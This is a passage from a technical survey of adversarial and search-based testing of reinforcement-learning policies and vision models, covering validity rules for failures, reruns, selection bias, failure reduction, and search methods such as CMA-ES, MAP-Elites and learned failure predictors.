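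Some estimates of regret don't need a second policy. MaxMC, one of the most common, takes the highest return seen so far on a configuration as the best possible and subtracts the return predicted by the policy's own value estimate. Rutherford and colleagues checked it on 2,500 JaxNav maps, chosen to cover the full range of success rates. The scores rose slightly with the policy's success rate, so a search guided by them could favour maps that the policy already handles. The researchers suspect that the policy predicts its own return poorly because it sees so little of the map. True regret worked well in the settings where they could compute it.

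Inflated predictions can also give high scores to unsolvable configurations. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) treats any configuration that no attempt has ever solved as unsolvable and penalises it. This rule is sensible for training, but in testing it would hide solvable configurations that no attempt has solved yet, which may be the most important kind to find.

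### Deciding whether a crash was avoidable

In driving there is no path-finding program to show that a task is solvable, and other cars can make a crash unavoidable. The most convincing check is to have another driver succeed. *From Attacks to Curricula*, a 2026 paper on training driving policies, replays each generated scenario with an expert policy. A scenario is solvable if the expert gets through it, but it may still be solvable if the expert crashes, because a better driver might have succeeded. *SaFeR* (2026) instead estimates the set of all states from which a car could still avoid a collision, and keeps its scenarios inside that set. In principle this shows that a scenario is solvable without needing a good driver, but the method learns the set from recorded data, so its boundary can be wrong.

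Formulas are cheaper and easier to inspect. Humeniuk and colleagues require the other car to leave a safe distance when it cuts in or brakes. For cars that can both slow down at 5 m/s², with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a minimum gap of 5 metres, the distance is

d = (v_f² − v_l²)/10 + 0.2 v_f + 5,

where v_f is the speed of the car behind and v_l that of the car in front, in metres per second. At 25 m/s each, the safe distance is 10 metres. If the car behind is doing 29 and the one in front 20, it is about 55 metres. A collision is invalid if the other car broke this rule, or if it accelerated into the tested car from behind.

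This rule establishes whether the other car left enough room, but a competent driver might still have avoided the crash, for example by swerving round a car that cut in at 8 metres. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) tests avoidability directly. It counts a collision as avoidable if, at some instant in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop. The stopping distance is v²/13 + 1.5 metres, which assumes braking at 6.5 m/s².

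The two-second window can class a collision as unavoidable even if the obstacle had been in plain view for a minute. A car that drives into a stationary obstacle at a constant speed of v m/s is 2v metres away when the window opens. Above about 25 m/s, that is less than its stopping distance, so the collision counts as unavoidable if the car also has no room to swerve. *Teach-to-Crash* describes its measure as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault, which seems right. An evaluator who uses a formula like this should watch recordings of some of the rejected crashes as well as the accepted ones.

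### Pass/fail scores, safety margins and loopholes

A pass/fail score can't guide the search until it finds a failure, because all 99,999,000 passing configurations in the warehouse get the same score. A graded score, such as the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle, can guide it earlier. Suppose the distance shrinks by 10 cm for each of the five settings that takes its dangerous value. The searcher can then go through the eight settings one at a time, try the nine other values of each and keep the value that gives the smallest distance. It will reach a collision in at most 73 runs, whereas random testing takes 100,000 on average. But if the distance stays the same until all five values are in place, the graded score is no better than pass/fail.

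Most searches use both continuous measures and pass/fail rules. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous measures to guide its search and a pass/fail rule to decide what counts as a failure. In its emergency-braking test, a failure means that the car comes within a metre of a pedestrian while the car is moving. If the car didn't have to be moving, the search could produce a failure by having the pedestrian walk up to a car that had stopped correctly.

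Humeniuk and colleagues score the adversary on both closeness and validity. At each step, it receives the fraction by which it has cut the safe distance, and a valid collision adds a bonus of 30. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and the adversary stays 6 metres in front for all 40 steps, it receives 0.4 per step, or 16 in total, which is less than the bonus for a valid collision. With a bonus of 10, staying in front of the car would score higher than a quick crash, and the search could return many near misses.

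How a search is scored can matter more than how sophisticated it is. Humeniuk and colleagues compared an adversary that reacted to the tested car, but earned reward for any collision, with a genetic algorithm that fixed all the adversary's moves in advance. The genetic algorithm found more valid failures. They suggest this is probably because the reacting adversary's reward did not favor valid collisions over unrealistic ones.

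A search guided by a graded score can also miss failures that the score doesn't measure. *DriveFuzz* (2022) describes a search guided by a measure of driving quality, which leads it to unsafe manoeuvres. A car that drove smoothly to the wrong place might score well, so the score would not guide the search towards that failure. The search found 33 new bugs, some of them in the simulator rather than the driving software.

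Simulator faults are a general problem, because a search rewarded for finding failures will exploit any source of failure, including the simulator itself. Sorokin and colleagues' 2026 study shows how large the problem can be. They ran 592 scenarios with two driving systems in both a simpler simulator and a detailed one. Of the failures in the simpler simulator, 6.5% for one system and 9.3% for the other also occurred in the detailed one. The simpler simulator also missed most of the failures found in the detailed one. For the first system, the percentages imply that for every failure common to both simulators, the simpler one produced about 14 false alarms and missed about 8 failures.

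Their solution is a program that predicts, for each scenario, whether the two simulators will agree, and uses the faster one only when they probably will. In the same search time, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as using the detailed simulator alone. It still missed some failures. In the two cases the researchers report, 16% to 20% of a sample of scenarios that had passed in the faster simulator failed when rerun in the detailed one. Failures were confirmed only in the detailed simulator, which is itself an approximation of a real road.

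### Rerunning failures

The first check after the search is to rerun each failing configuration with fresh randomness. The third warehouse robot, for example, has a 1% chance of colliding on any run, so a search of 10,000 configurations would return about 100 collisions. If the evaluator reran all 100 configurations, about one would produce a collision again, which would show that the collisions had nothing to do with the configurations.

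Simulators add their own randomness, for instance through small timing differences. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its driving tests gave inconsistent results and discarded them. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco used a stricter check. They reran each selected failure five times in at least one simulator that the search had not used, and accepted it only if the car failed every time. Of the failures found with a single simulator, 47% passed, compared with 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which they agreed. The comparison is a little uneven because failures from a single simulator had to recur in two new simulators, while the others had to recur in only one.

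Requiring five failures out of five runs is a good way to find faults that don't depend on the simulator, but it discards serious intermittent ones. A policy that fails half the time on some configuration will fail five times in a row only about 3% of the time. A robot that hits someone on half its runs is unsafe, so an evaluator concerned with harm should keep such cases and report how many of the reruns failed.

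A rerun can also produce a different failure from the original. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), which generates variations on known driving failures, therefore sorts each result into one of four groups: an invalid scenario, no failure, a different failure, or a failure with the original cause. Only results in the last group support the original finding.

### Selection bias

Reruns are also needed to measure how badly the policy does on its worst configurations. A score computed from the same episodes used to pick those configurations is too low, as the third warehouse robot's tail score was.

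Gilewicz and colleagues give an example with 2,000 configurations, where the policy has a 0.5 chance of success on each attempt at any configuration. No configuration is harder than any other, so the true average success rate on any quarter of them is 0.5. The policy attempts each configuration four times. The chances of zero, one, two, three and four successes are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16.

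| Successes in four episodes | Expected configurations | Number in the apparent worst quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 1 | 500 | 375 |
| 2 | 750 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 | 0 |
| 4 | 125 | 0 |

The worst quarter contains 500 configurations, of which 125 have a success rate of 0 and 375 have a rate of 0.25. Their average is 375 × 0.25 / 500 = 0.1875. The whole gap between 0.1875 and 0.5 is due to chance. Reporting only the single worst configuration found would be even more misleading, since about 125 configurations seem to defeat the policy every time.

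Testing 2 million configurations instead of 2,000 leaves the proportions in the table and the 0.19 unchanged. Running more episodes per configuration reduces the bias. The worst quarter appears to score 0.34 with 16 episodes per configuration and about 0.44 with 100. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) makes the same point about choosing the best option in each of many experiments. The bias shrinks as each experiment gets larger, while adding experiments only makes the biased estimate more precise.

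A more efficient remedy is to score the selected configurations on a fresh batch of episodes, as Rutherford and colleagues do. Luck in the first batch doesn't affect the second, so the worst quarter in the example scores 0.5 on average, as it should. Splitting the episodes leaves fewer for selecting and for scoring, which makes the result less precise. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that researchers can recover some of the precision by swapping the roles of the two batches and averaging the results. Gilewicz and colleagues do this for their tail scores.

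Some error remains when configurations really differ, because a noisy ranking puts some wrong ones in the worst quarter. Suppose the policy's true success rate is 0.25 on 500 configurations and 0.75 on the other 1,500, so the true tail score is 0.25. With four episodes per batch, scoring on the ranking batch gives about 0.20, and scoring on a fresh batch gives about 0.37. The first is too low because of lucky and unlucky runs, and the second is too high because nearly a quarter of the selected configurations are easy ones. On average, the true score always lies between the two. With 16 episodes per batch, the two scores are about 0.25 and 0.26, so a large gap suggests that the ranking needs more episodes.

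### Reducing and grouping failures

A confirmed failure usually includes details that didn't contribute to it. The warehouse searcher might return a collision with particular values for all eight settings. To find which ones matter, the evaluator resets one setting at a time to its default and runs the robot again. If the robot still collides, that setting was irrelevant and can stay at its default. After eight runs, only load, glare, battery level, floor type and speed limit are left.

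Long failures need a faster method, such as delta debugging, which Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software. It starts from a case that works and a list of changes that make it fail. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes how the algorithm splits the list in two and tests each half. If one half fails by itself, the algorithm continues with that half. Otherwise it divides the list into smaller parts, testing each part alone and then the whole list without that part. It stops when removing any single change makes the failure disappear. The result may not be the smallest possible list, because two changes can cancel each other out, so that the failure remains if both are removed but disappears if only one is.

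*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that randomness can disrupt this process, because a single run can make a relevant detail look irrelevant or the reverse. If the warehouse robot collided in only 70% of runs with the five dangerous values, the evaluator would have a 34% chance of correctly dropping all three irrelevant settings with one run per reset. Doing four runs per reset and counting any collision as a failure would raise that chance to about 98%.

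A shortened version of a failing case also has to reproduce the same failure. *VERSE* (2026) shortens recorded runs of language-model agents. One run had 103 steps and failed 14 of its task's tests. Shortened versions with 8 and 12 steps failed only 5 of those 14, so the method rejected both. Even under this rule, the median failed run shrank from 129 steps to 8. About a fifth of the failed runs couldn't be shortened at all.

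Reduction makes it easier to count distinct faults. The warehouse has 1,000 colliding configurations, but they all reduce to the same five values, so they count as one fault. Searches often return many variants of the same failure. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) notes that two failing scenes may differ only in the slight rotation of a piece of luggage.

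When reduction takes too much computation, researchers group failures by what happened. Humeniuk and colleagues first remove near-duplicates by comparing the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before the collision. They then describe each remaining failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and group sequences that differ by only a few events. About 200 failures per policy fell into about 12 groups. Bartlett and colleagues instead group the recorded paths of the car or robot. In their self-driving task, a search that rewarded variety as well as likely failure found up to 83% more distinct failures than a search for failure alone.

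Counting groups of failures instead of individual failures can change which search seems better. For one of Humeniuk and colleagues' two policies, varying the starting conditions with a genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than varying them at random. But the number of groups was not significantly different, so most of the extra failures may have been similar to others the algorithm had already found.

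Similar failures can have different causes. Two crashes after a cut-in might look alike even though the policy detected the other car too late in one and braked too gently in the other. Grouping also depends on thresholds that people choose, so a count of 12 failure types could easily have been 8 or 20. A better test of a common cause is to repair one failure and see whether the others in its group disappear.

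### Whether the failures are contrived

Whether a test found by adversarial search is fair and how often its situation occurs are separate questions. The warehouse configuration is a valid test because it is possible and a competent robot would get through it. How often it occurs should be measured, because it is hard to judge by looking at the configuration. A developer who sees the warehouse collision may object that its five settings are an absurd coincidence that no customer will ever encounter. This common objection to adversarial search confuses the two questions.

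Reduction often changes how common a failure appears to be. Each colliding configuration, with all eight settings specified, occurs once in 100 million runs. But slope, crowding and aisle width make no difference, so the collision occurs once in 100,000 runs. A company whose robots make 10,000 runs a day would have one about every ten days. In the building with west-facing windows, it would have one every two days. The evaluator could not have known from the original find that many other configurations cause the same collision.

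A failure can also be realistic but invalid. Drivers cut in too closely every day, so a collision after such a manoeuvre is realistic. Under Humeniuk and colleagues' rule it is still invalid as evidence against the policy, because the other car left too little room. A company planning to put the car on the road would still want to know about the collision, perhaps to make the car keep a larger gap, so it makes sense to file invalid failures separately instead of deleting them.

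Another form of the objection is that the failure exists only in simulation. The evaluator can respond by physically rebuilding some of the failing configurations, as the in-car study did with scenes that had confused its vision-language models. For a language-model agent, the corresponding worry is that the test looks artificial to the model.

The objection is sometimes right. If a failure is valid but would happen once in a thousand years of use and only dent a box, the developer can reasonably leave it alone. Retraining the robot to avoid it could even make ordinary runs worse. But this argument depends on an estimate of how often the failure would happen, and the developer should have to produce that estimate.

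## Searching by sampling and optimisation

Once the rules are fixed, the evaluator needs a way to choose which configuration to run next. Earlier results help more with this choice if the score changes before the policy fails.

### Random sampling

Random sampling is the baseline that any search ought to beat. In the first warehouse, each draw has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a collision, so the chance of at least one collision in *n* draws is

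1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

For 10,000 draws this is 9.5%. An even chance takes about 69,000 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 300,000.

These numbers depend only on the share of configurations that fail, not on the number of settings or whether the score is graded. If one configuration in 100 failed, 300 draws would give a 95% chance of finding a failure, and an elaborate search would hardly be worth setting up. Random sampling also suits an evaluator with many machines, because the draws can run in parallel.

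### Changing one setting at a time

This search tries each setting's values in turn and keeps the worst, as in the example of the robot's distance from obstacles. Suppose the safety score instead counts how many of the five dangerous values are present, and the starting configuration has load 7, glare 3, battery level 2, floor type 1 and speed limit 5. Only the battery level is dangerous, so the score is 1. The search tries the other nine loads, one run each, and load 4 raises the score to 2. Glare 9 then raises it to 3, and so on. The search reaches a collision after at most 1 + 5 × 9 = 46 runs if it varies the five relevant settings first. If slope, crowding and aisle width come first, it takes up to 27 more runs, for a maximum of 73.

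With only pass/fail results, the same search has no signal to follow and stays where it started. Its 73 runs include a collision only if the starting configuration already had at least four of the five dangerous values, and a random start has a 0.046% chance of this. Drawing 73 configurations at random has a 0.073% chance of including a collision. The search does slightly worse than random sampling because its tests are so similar that collisions tend to occur together in the same search.

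A graded score can mislead this kind of search too. Suppose glare 9 and battery level 2 each make the robot slow down, which increases its distance from obstacles, but only the two together are dangerous. A search that changes one setting at a time will reject both. Changing two settings at once would solve the problem, but each configuration then has 28 × 81 = 2,268 alternatives instead of 72. This kind of search works best with a modest number of settings whose effects are mostly independent. It also lets the evaluator see which changes made the result worse.

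### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of configurations. It scores them all, picks parents mainly from those on which the policy did worst, and combines pairs of parents to make new configurations (crossover). It then makes small random changes to the new configurations (mutation), keeps the worst-scoring members of the old and new groups, and repeats.

In a random population of 50 warehouse configurations, about four have two or more of the dangerous values. One might have load 4 and glare 9, and another might have floor type 6 and speed limit 7. A child that takes its load and glare from the first and everything else from the second has four dangerous values. If mutation changes one random setting to a random new value, it has a 1 in 72 chance of producing the fifth dangerous value.

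When the score counts how many settings have dangerous values, evolutionary search is not much better than changing one setting at a time. It is more useful when settings have to change together, or when configurations don't have a fixed list of settings. In the parking task that Bartlett and colleagues used, for example, mutation can add, remove or move a parked car. Their search evolves 50 configurations for up to 50 generations and scores them with a learned predictor of failure to save simulator time.

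The search starts from configurations on which the policy failed during training, rather than from random ones. This directs it to weak spots early but makes the results easy to overstate. *DreamTest* (2026) points out that in such searches, the final policy may no longer fail on some of the starting configurations, and the search may simply return failures it was given. Its remedy is to rerun the starting configurations with the final policy and count only new failures.

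### CMA-ES

Camera position, brightness and many other settings are continuous, and their effects often depend on each other. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) suits searches over such settings. It samples configurations from a Gaussian distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards configurations where the policy performs badly. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) describes the steps, which for testing a policy are as follows.

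1. Draw a batch of configurations *x* = *m* + σ*z*, where *m* is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and *z* comes from a normal distribution whose covariance matrix sets the cloud's shape.
2. Run the policy on each configuration and rank them from the worst result to the best.
3. Move the centre to a weighted average of the worse half, giving the most weight to the worst.
4. Stretch the cloud along the directions that led to bad results.
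5. Enlarge the cloud if its recent moves have gone the same way, and shrink it if they have cancelled out.

Suppose the searcher shifts a camera by −3, −1, 2 and 4 cm, and the policy does worst at 4 cm and second worst at 2 cm. If those two shifts get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the centre of the sampling distribution moves from 0 to 3.3 cm. If the policy does badly when the camera moves right and the light dims together, the distribution stretches in that combined direction, so later samples tend to change both at once.

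The default batch has only 13 configurations for 25 settings and 16 for 69. But the covariance matrix contains 325 separate numbers for 25 settings and 2,415 for 69, so learning a good shape can take many batches. The cloud can also settle on a configuration that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst overall. Larger batches make this less likely but slow the search. Hansen recommends restarting several times with increasing batch sizes.

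CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the results. Doubling every score would change nothing, but ties leave it with no direction to move in. Hansen advises treating a batch of equal scores as a reason to stop and rethink the objective. The warehouse robot would produce such batches almost every time under pass/fail scoring. (The warehouse is a poor fit for CMA-ES anyway, since floor types have no natural order.)

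Liu and colleagues avoided ties in their tests of robot arms by scoring each altered scene on how far the policy's actions departed from its actions in the unaltered scene. An arm can often do a task in several ways, so different actions may be harmless. They therefore added a large bonus to the score when the policy failed the task. Across the four groups of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA failed 28% to 60% of the time with random lighting and 48% to 89% of the time with lighting selected by CMA-ES.

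### Searches that reward variety

Quality-diversity methods look for failures that are both severe and different from each other, so that the search doesn't return many versions of one fault. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the best-known of these methods, MAP-Elites. The evaluator first chooses some features, such as the robot's speed and the kind of error it makes, and divides their possible values into a grid. The search fills part of the grid with random configurations. It then repeatedly picks a stored configuration, alters it slightly and runs the policy. It stores the new configuration in the cell that matches the result if that cell is empty or holds a less severe failure. The search therefore keeps a mild failure of a rare kind even if it has found much worse failures in other cells.

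How well this works depends on the choice of features. If the warehouse evaluator made a grid from slope and crowding, the search could fill all 100 cells with the same collision, because neither setting affects whether it happens. Features of the policy's behaviour usually work better than features of the configuration, although they too can put failures with the same cause in different cells.

Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) took this approach with legged robots in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*. They built each terrain from eight bumps or hollows, each described by eight numbers for its position, shape and height, making 64 numbers in all. Their grid separated terrains by the mix of errors the robot made, such as stumbling, turning the wrong way or landing too hard, and by whether its body hit the ground. They used CMA-ES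 to propose terrains. The robot's policy attempted each terrain 20 times, and the score favoured terrains on which it failed in a consistent way.

For Cassie, a two-legged robot, the search ran 4 million simulations in about eight hours on two graphics cards and kept 930 terrains. One of them showed that the robot veered to one side on narrow platforms, but only at a particular width. A person designing platforms by hand would have needed some luck to choose that width.

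Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues then compared three kinds of terrain, using policies trained only on hand-built stairs, slopes and obstacles. In the hard random terrains, every bump was at its maximum height or depth.

| Robot | Hand-built terrain | Hard random terrain | Searched terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie (two legs) | 99.7% | 92.8% | 74.3% |
| ANYmal (four legs) | 97.1% | 86.5% | 59.8% |

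These success rates count every run in which the robot's body never hits anything, including runs where the robot gets stuck halfway. Further training on a mixture of hand-built and other searched terrains raised the policies' success on the searched test terrains to 95.7% for Cassie and 91.4% for ANYmal. Most of the body collisions were therefore avoidable, but some of the terrains may still be impossible to cross, since the method doesn't guarantee otherwise.

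Rewarding variety can reduce the total number of failures found. In the parking task, Bartlett and colleagues found that it lowered the median number of failures per search from 14.5 to 10 but raised the number of distinct groups of failures from 5 to 7. On a simulated humanoid, the median number of distinct failures was one whether or not they rewarded variety. An evaluator who wants to know how many things are wrong with a policy should generally reward variety, while one who needs only the most severe failure can reward severity alone.

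A grid can also help with coarse scores. Zhao and colleagues ran each robot-arm environment only four times, so many environments tied. If a search rewarded an environment only for beating the highest failure rate so far in its cell, the first with three failures in four runs would get 0.75 and the next like it would get nothing. They instead gave each cell a threshold that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each higher failure rate, and they rewarded environments for the amount by which they exceeded it. The first environment gets 0.75 and raises the threshold to 0.075, so the next gets 0.675. CMA-ES can then distinguish a cell with many severe failures from a cell with few. This doesn't help if every run passes, because the thresholds all stay at zero.

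### Short searches, long searches and planted flaws

The best search method can depend on how many tests the evaluator can run. An early comparison, *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), tested image classifiers on pictures of three-dimensional objects. It compared two methods for choosing nine camera and lighting settings. One used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next test where the model predicts a bad result or is very uncertain. The other used a small neural network that learned by trial and error to choose settings that confused the classifier.

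| Searcher, testing the ResNet34 classifier | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |
| Learned searcher | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |

The percentages are the average probability that the classifier gave the right answer. Bayesian optimisation made progress sooner, but the learned searcher later found much worse cases. The learned searcher trained in batches of 32, so if each step was one batch, it used far more images than Bayesian optimisation over 500 steps. The result supports using Bayesian optimisation when each test takes a lot of time or computation, but it doesn't show which method is better for the same number of images.

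Shu and colleagues also tested whether a search could find a flaw they had planted. They trained a classifier only on views within 30 degrees of horizontal, then let the learned searcher use any angle. Many of the images the classifier got wrong fell into two groups, views from above and views from below. This is a good way to check a searcher because the evaluator knows what the search should find. But the planted flaw covered two-thirds of the possible range of elevations, so random sampling would have found it too. Testing whether a search can find rare failures requires planting a rare flaw.

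### Searching maze layouts

In 2019, Ruderman and colleagues ran one of the first searches of this kind to test policies. They searched over maze layouts and found mazes where policies with human-level average scores failed. These mazes were surprisingly simple, so the difficulty of the task probably doesn't explain the failures. The policies may have had little practice with very simple layouts because a random maze generator rarely produces them.

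Mazes that defeated one policy also defeated others, even some with significantly different neural-network architectures. This transfer suggests a common cause, such as the training mazes or the training method, because an accident of one training run would be unlikely to produce the same failure in a different network. It also makes a failure found in one policy worth testing on others.

### Two million searched scenes per model

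The largest comparison here between random sampling and search comes from Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*. They tested vision models, which interpret a single image, and not policies. They wrote four programs that turn a list of numbers into a scene and its right answer:

- 25 numbers for a wavy chequered surface, where the model estimates which way each point faces
- 13 numbers for a simple room, where the model marks the pixels that belong to a chair
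- 69 numbers for a room with up to eight objects, with the same chair task
- 49 numbers for a room with a person, where the model locates the person's joints

The programs keep objects from overlapping and from hiding too much of the chair or person, so a good model should be able to find the answer in every scene.

For each trained model, the researchers searched 2 million scenes. They chose half of these using DIRECT-L, which divides the space into boxes, tests their centres, and subdivides boxes that are large or have given bad results. They chose the other half using CMA-ES, with batches of 512 and restarts. They also tested each model on the same 65,536 random scenes. Finally, they tested the worst scenes from each model's search on all the other models. There were five training methods and five models per method, so these pooled scenes came from 50 million tests.

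One of the five methods was adversarial training. As the model learned, several CMA-ES searches tracked the scenes where its errors were largest, and those scenes went into its training data along with some random ones. The table compares adversarial training with the better of two ordinary methods that train on random scenes. Each figure is an average over five models.

| Task and error measure | Training | Largest error in 65,536 random scenes | Worst error in pooled search |
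|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (degrees) | Ordinary | 5.5 | 43.4 |
| Surface (degrees) | Adversarial | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Chair, 13 numbers | Ordinary | 0.004 | 4.77 |
| Chair, 13 numbers | Adversarial | 0.030 | 0.72 |
| Chair, 69 numbers | Ordinary | 0.016 | 2.50 |
| Chair, 69 numbers | Adversarial | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| Person (millimetres) | Ordinary | 114 | 569 |
| Person (millimetres) | Adversarial | 97 | 320 |

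The chair error is the average over all pixels of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right label. An error of 0.004 means that *p* is typically about 99.6%, and an error of 4.77 means that it is about 0.8%. On the simpler chair task, the ordinary models were almost perfect on every random scene, but on some other scenes they were confidently wrong about most of the image. The search found an error about 1,200 times the largest one in the random test.

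Random testing and random training can both easily miss such failures. If a flaw affected one in 10 million scenes, a test of 65,536 random scenes would have a 99.3% chance of missing it. Each model trained on 5.12 million scenes, so ordinary training would more likely than not include no examples of it.

Random testing also gave the wrong order on both chair tasks. The adversarially trained models had a larger maximum error than the ordinary ones in random scenes, but a much smaller one under search. The random-test differences are tiny, however, and on the simpler chair task the errors of the adversarially trained models varied so much that one or two models probably account for most of the gap. On the other two tasks, the adversarially trained models did better in both random testing and search. Random scenes are a reasonable way to estimate how these models usually perform, but the largest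 error in those scenes is not a reliable way to decide which models have the better worst case.

Adversarial training greatly improved worst-case performance but did not solve the problem. On all four tasks, the worst case found by search was less severe for every adversarially trained model than for any model trained another way. But the worst-case errors of 0.72 and 0.81 were still slightly higher than the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every pixel a 50% chance of being part of a chair. Adversarial training also increased error in ordinary scenes. On the person task, the median error rose from 16 to 27 millimetres.

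Since CMA-ES guided both the training and half of the testing, the models might have learned to handle the cases that CMA-ES tends to find while remaining weak on others. Nugent and Deng reduced this risk by testing with a stronger version of CMA-ES, adding DIRECT-L, and trying inputs on which other models had failed. They couldn't remove the risk entirely, because nobody knows the true worst case.

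The researchers also searched for failures in three large general-purpose vision models that hadn't trained on these scenes. Searching 100,000 scenes was enough to find one where SAM 3D Body, which estimates human poses, misplaced the joints by more than a metre. On both chair tasks, the worst error of SAM 3, which marks objects in images, was over 270 times its median error. Some of the worst scenes for these models also look difficult to people, particularly the chequered surfaces and the simple rooms, so some of the large errors are less surprising than they seem.

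A search this large would be hard to run on most policies. On one graphics card, the chair programs produce 350 to 870 scenes a second, so 2 million scenes take between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. If each run of a robot took 30 seconds, 2 million runs would take almost two years on a single machine. Each scene also gives a continuous error for a vision model, whereas a policy's result is often just success or failure. A large error in marking a chair may not make a robot crash if the robot only needs to know that something is in the way.

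### Pooling failures across models

The pooled search showed how much the separate searches had missed. On the chequered surfaces, trying other models' failures raised the worst error by at most 5% for any training method, so the separate searches had done about equally well. On the person task and the simpler chair task, the worst error rose by factors of at most 1.54 and 1.69 respectively. But on the 69-number chair task, it rose by a factor of 2.65 for the adversarially trained models, compared with at most 1.58 for the other methods.

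The separate searches had therefore made adversarial training look better than it was. Even after 2 million tests each, they had missed severe failures in the adversarially trained models, which were then exposed by scenes from searches on other models. This testing method uses the same transfer that Ruderman and colleagues saw between maze policies.

Nugent and Deng attribute the difficulty to the number of dimensions. The program probably makes it worse by placing each object on the free square nearest its target. A small change in one number can move an object onto a square that another object would have taken, so that the second object moves too. CMA-ES works best when nearby configurations give similar results. Adversarial training may also have left failures that occupy smaller regions, which would be harder for any search to find.

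Pooling requires only a few extra tests per model once the other searches are complete. It also works across successive versions of one policy, but old failures will be least useful for finding a flaw that only the newest version has. For such flaws, the evaluator still has to rely on the fresh search. If that search finds nothing in a space as large and irregular as that of the 69-number rooms, severe failures may well remain.

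## Predicting where a policy fails and estimating how often

When failures are rare, pass/fail results give a search algorithm almost nothing to learn from. If Uesato and colleagues had tested their median humanoid policy for as many episodes as it had trained, a little under 300,000, they would have seen about three falls. A starting pose has more than 20 joint angles, and three falls can't show which angles matter.

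Uesato and colleagues found more examples of failure in the training log, because a policy fails much more often while it is still learning and the log records where it failed.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

The method trains a failure predictor, a program that takes a configuration and gives the probability that the policy will fail on it.

1. During training, record each episode's configuration, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the training algorithm added to the policy's actions, and whether the policy failed.
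2. Discard the earliest episodes, in which the policy fails almost everywhere. Uesato and colleagues kept the last 200,000 episodes for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for a simulated racing car.
3. Train a neural network to predict failure from the configuration, the stage of training and the amount of noise.
4. Draw a large batch of random configurations (10,000 for the humanoid, 1,000 for the car) and ask the network how likely the finished policy is to fail on each.
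5. Run the policy only on the configuration with the highest prediction. If it passes, draw a new batch and repeat.

This saves time because a prediction is much quicker than a run. Predictors make mistakes, so the search draws a new batch each time to avoid getting stuck on a configuration that only looks dangerous. If the predictor were perfect, repeatedly running the most dangerous configuration would find a failure fastest.

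The method assumes that old and new versions of the policy fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product, g(*x*) × h(θ), where g is how dangerous configuration *x* is for every version and h is how prone version θ is to failing. If an early version fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples of failure for learning g. The log gives little information about h for the final version, but an error in h multiplies every prediction by the same number, so the ranking of configurations doesn't change.

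Suppose an early version of the first warehouse robot collided whenever at least three of the five dangerous values were present. That happens about once in 117 runs, so 100,000 training runs would include about 850 collisions. A predictor could learn from them that each dangerous value adds risk, and it would probably rank the configurations with all five near the top. But if the early version collided only on steep slopes, and training fixed that, relying on the predictor would focus the evaluator's tests on steep slopes and away from the remaining flaw.

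The assumption held well in the 2018 experiments. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find a failure, with the range across five policies in brackets.

| Task | Random testing | Replaying training failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

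For the humanoid, the expected time to find a fall dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor. The method was not very sensitive to batch size. With a tenth as many candidates per batch, the medians rose to 23 episodes for driving and 173 for the humanoid, still far below those for random testing.

Replaying the configurations on which the policy failed during training is simpler, and for most of the humanoid policies it worked much better than random testing. But a policy can learn to handle the particular cases it failed on and still have the underlying weakness. For one humanoid policy, replaying every recorded failure found no new ones. For the driving policies, fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the test distribution could produce, and the finished policies passed all of those.

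### Searching with the predictor's score

A predictor also solves the problem of pass/fail scores, because its predicted chance of failure changes gradually. INDAGO, a tool presented in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023), trains a classifier on the configurations and outcomes in the training log. It then changes configurations step by step, or with an evolutionary search, to raise the predicted chance of failure. It can choose which setting to change by computing how strongly the prediction depends on each one. INDAGO runs the policy only on the final candidates.

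The classifiers predicted failures poorly. In a parking task, only 24% of the configurations that the classifier marked as failures were recorded failures, and it caught only 17% of the recorded failures. In a driving task, the figures were 25% and 12%. Such a classifier can still help a search, which needs only a rough indication of which changes make failure more likely.

Biagiola and Tonella compared INDAGO with random testing and with the method of Uesato and colleagues, which ranks random candidates. Each method produced 100 configurations. Four of INDAGO's eight variants started from random configurations, and the other four started from failures in the training log.

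| Task | Random testing | Ranking random candidates | INDAGO, random starts | INDAGO, starts from recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1 | 13 | 4–8 | 5–27 |
| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 | 1–4 | 2–4 |
| Driving | 1 | 5 | 2–6 | 4–42 |

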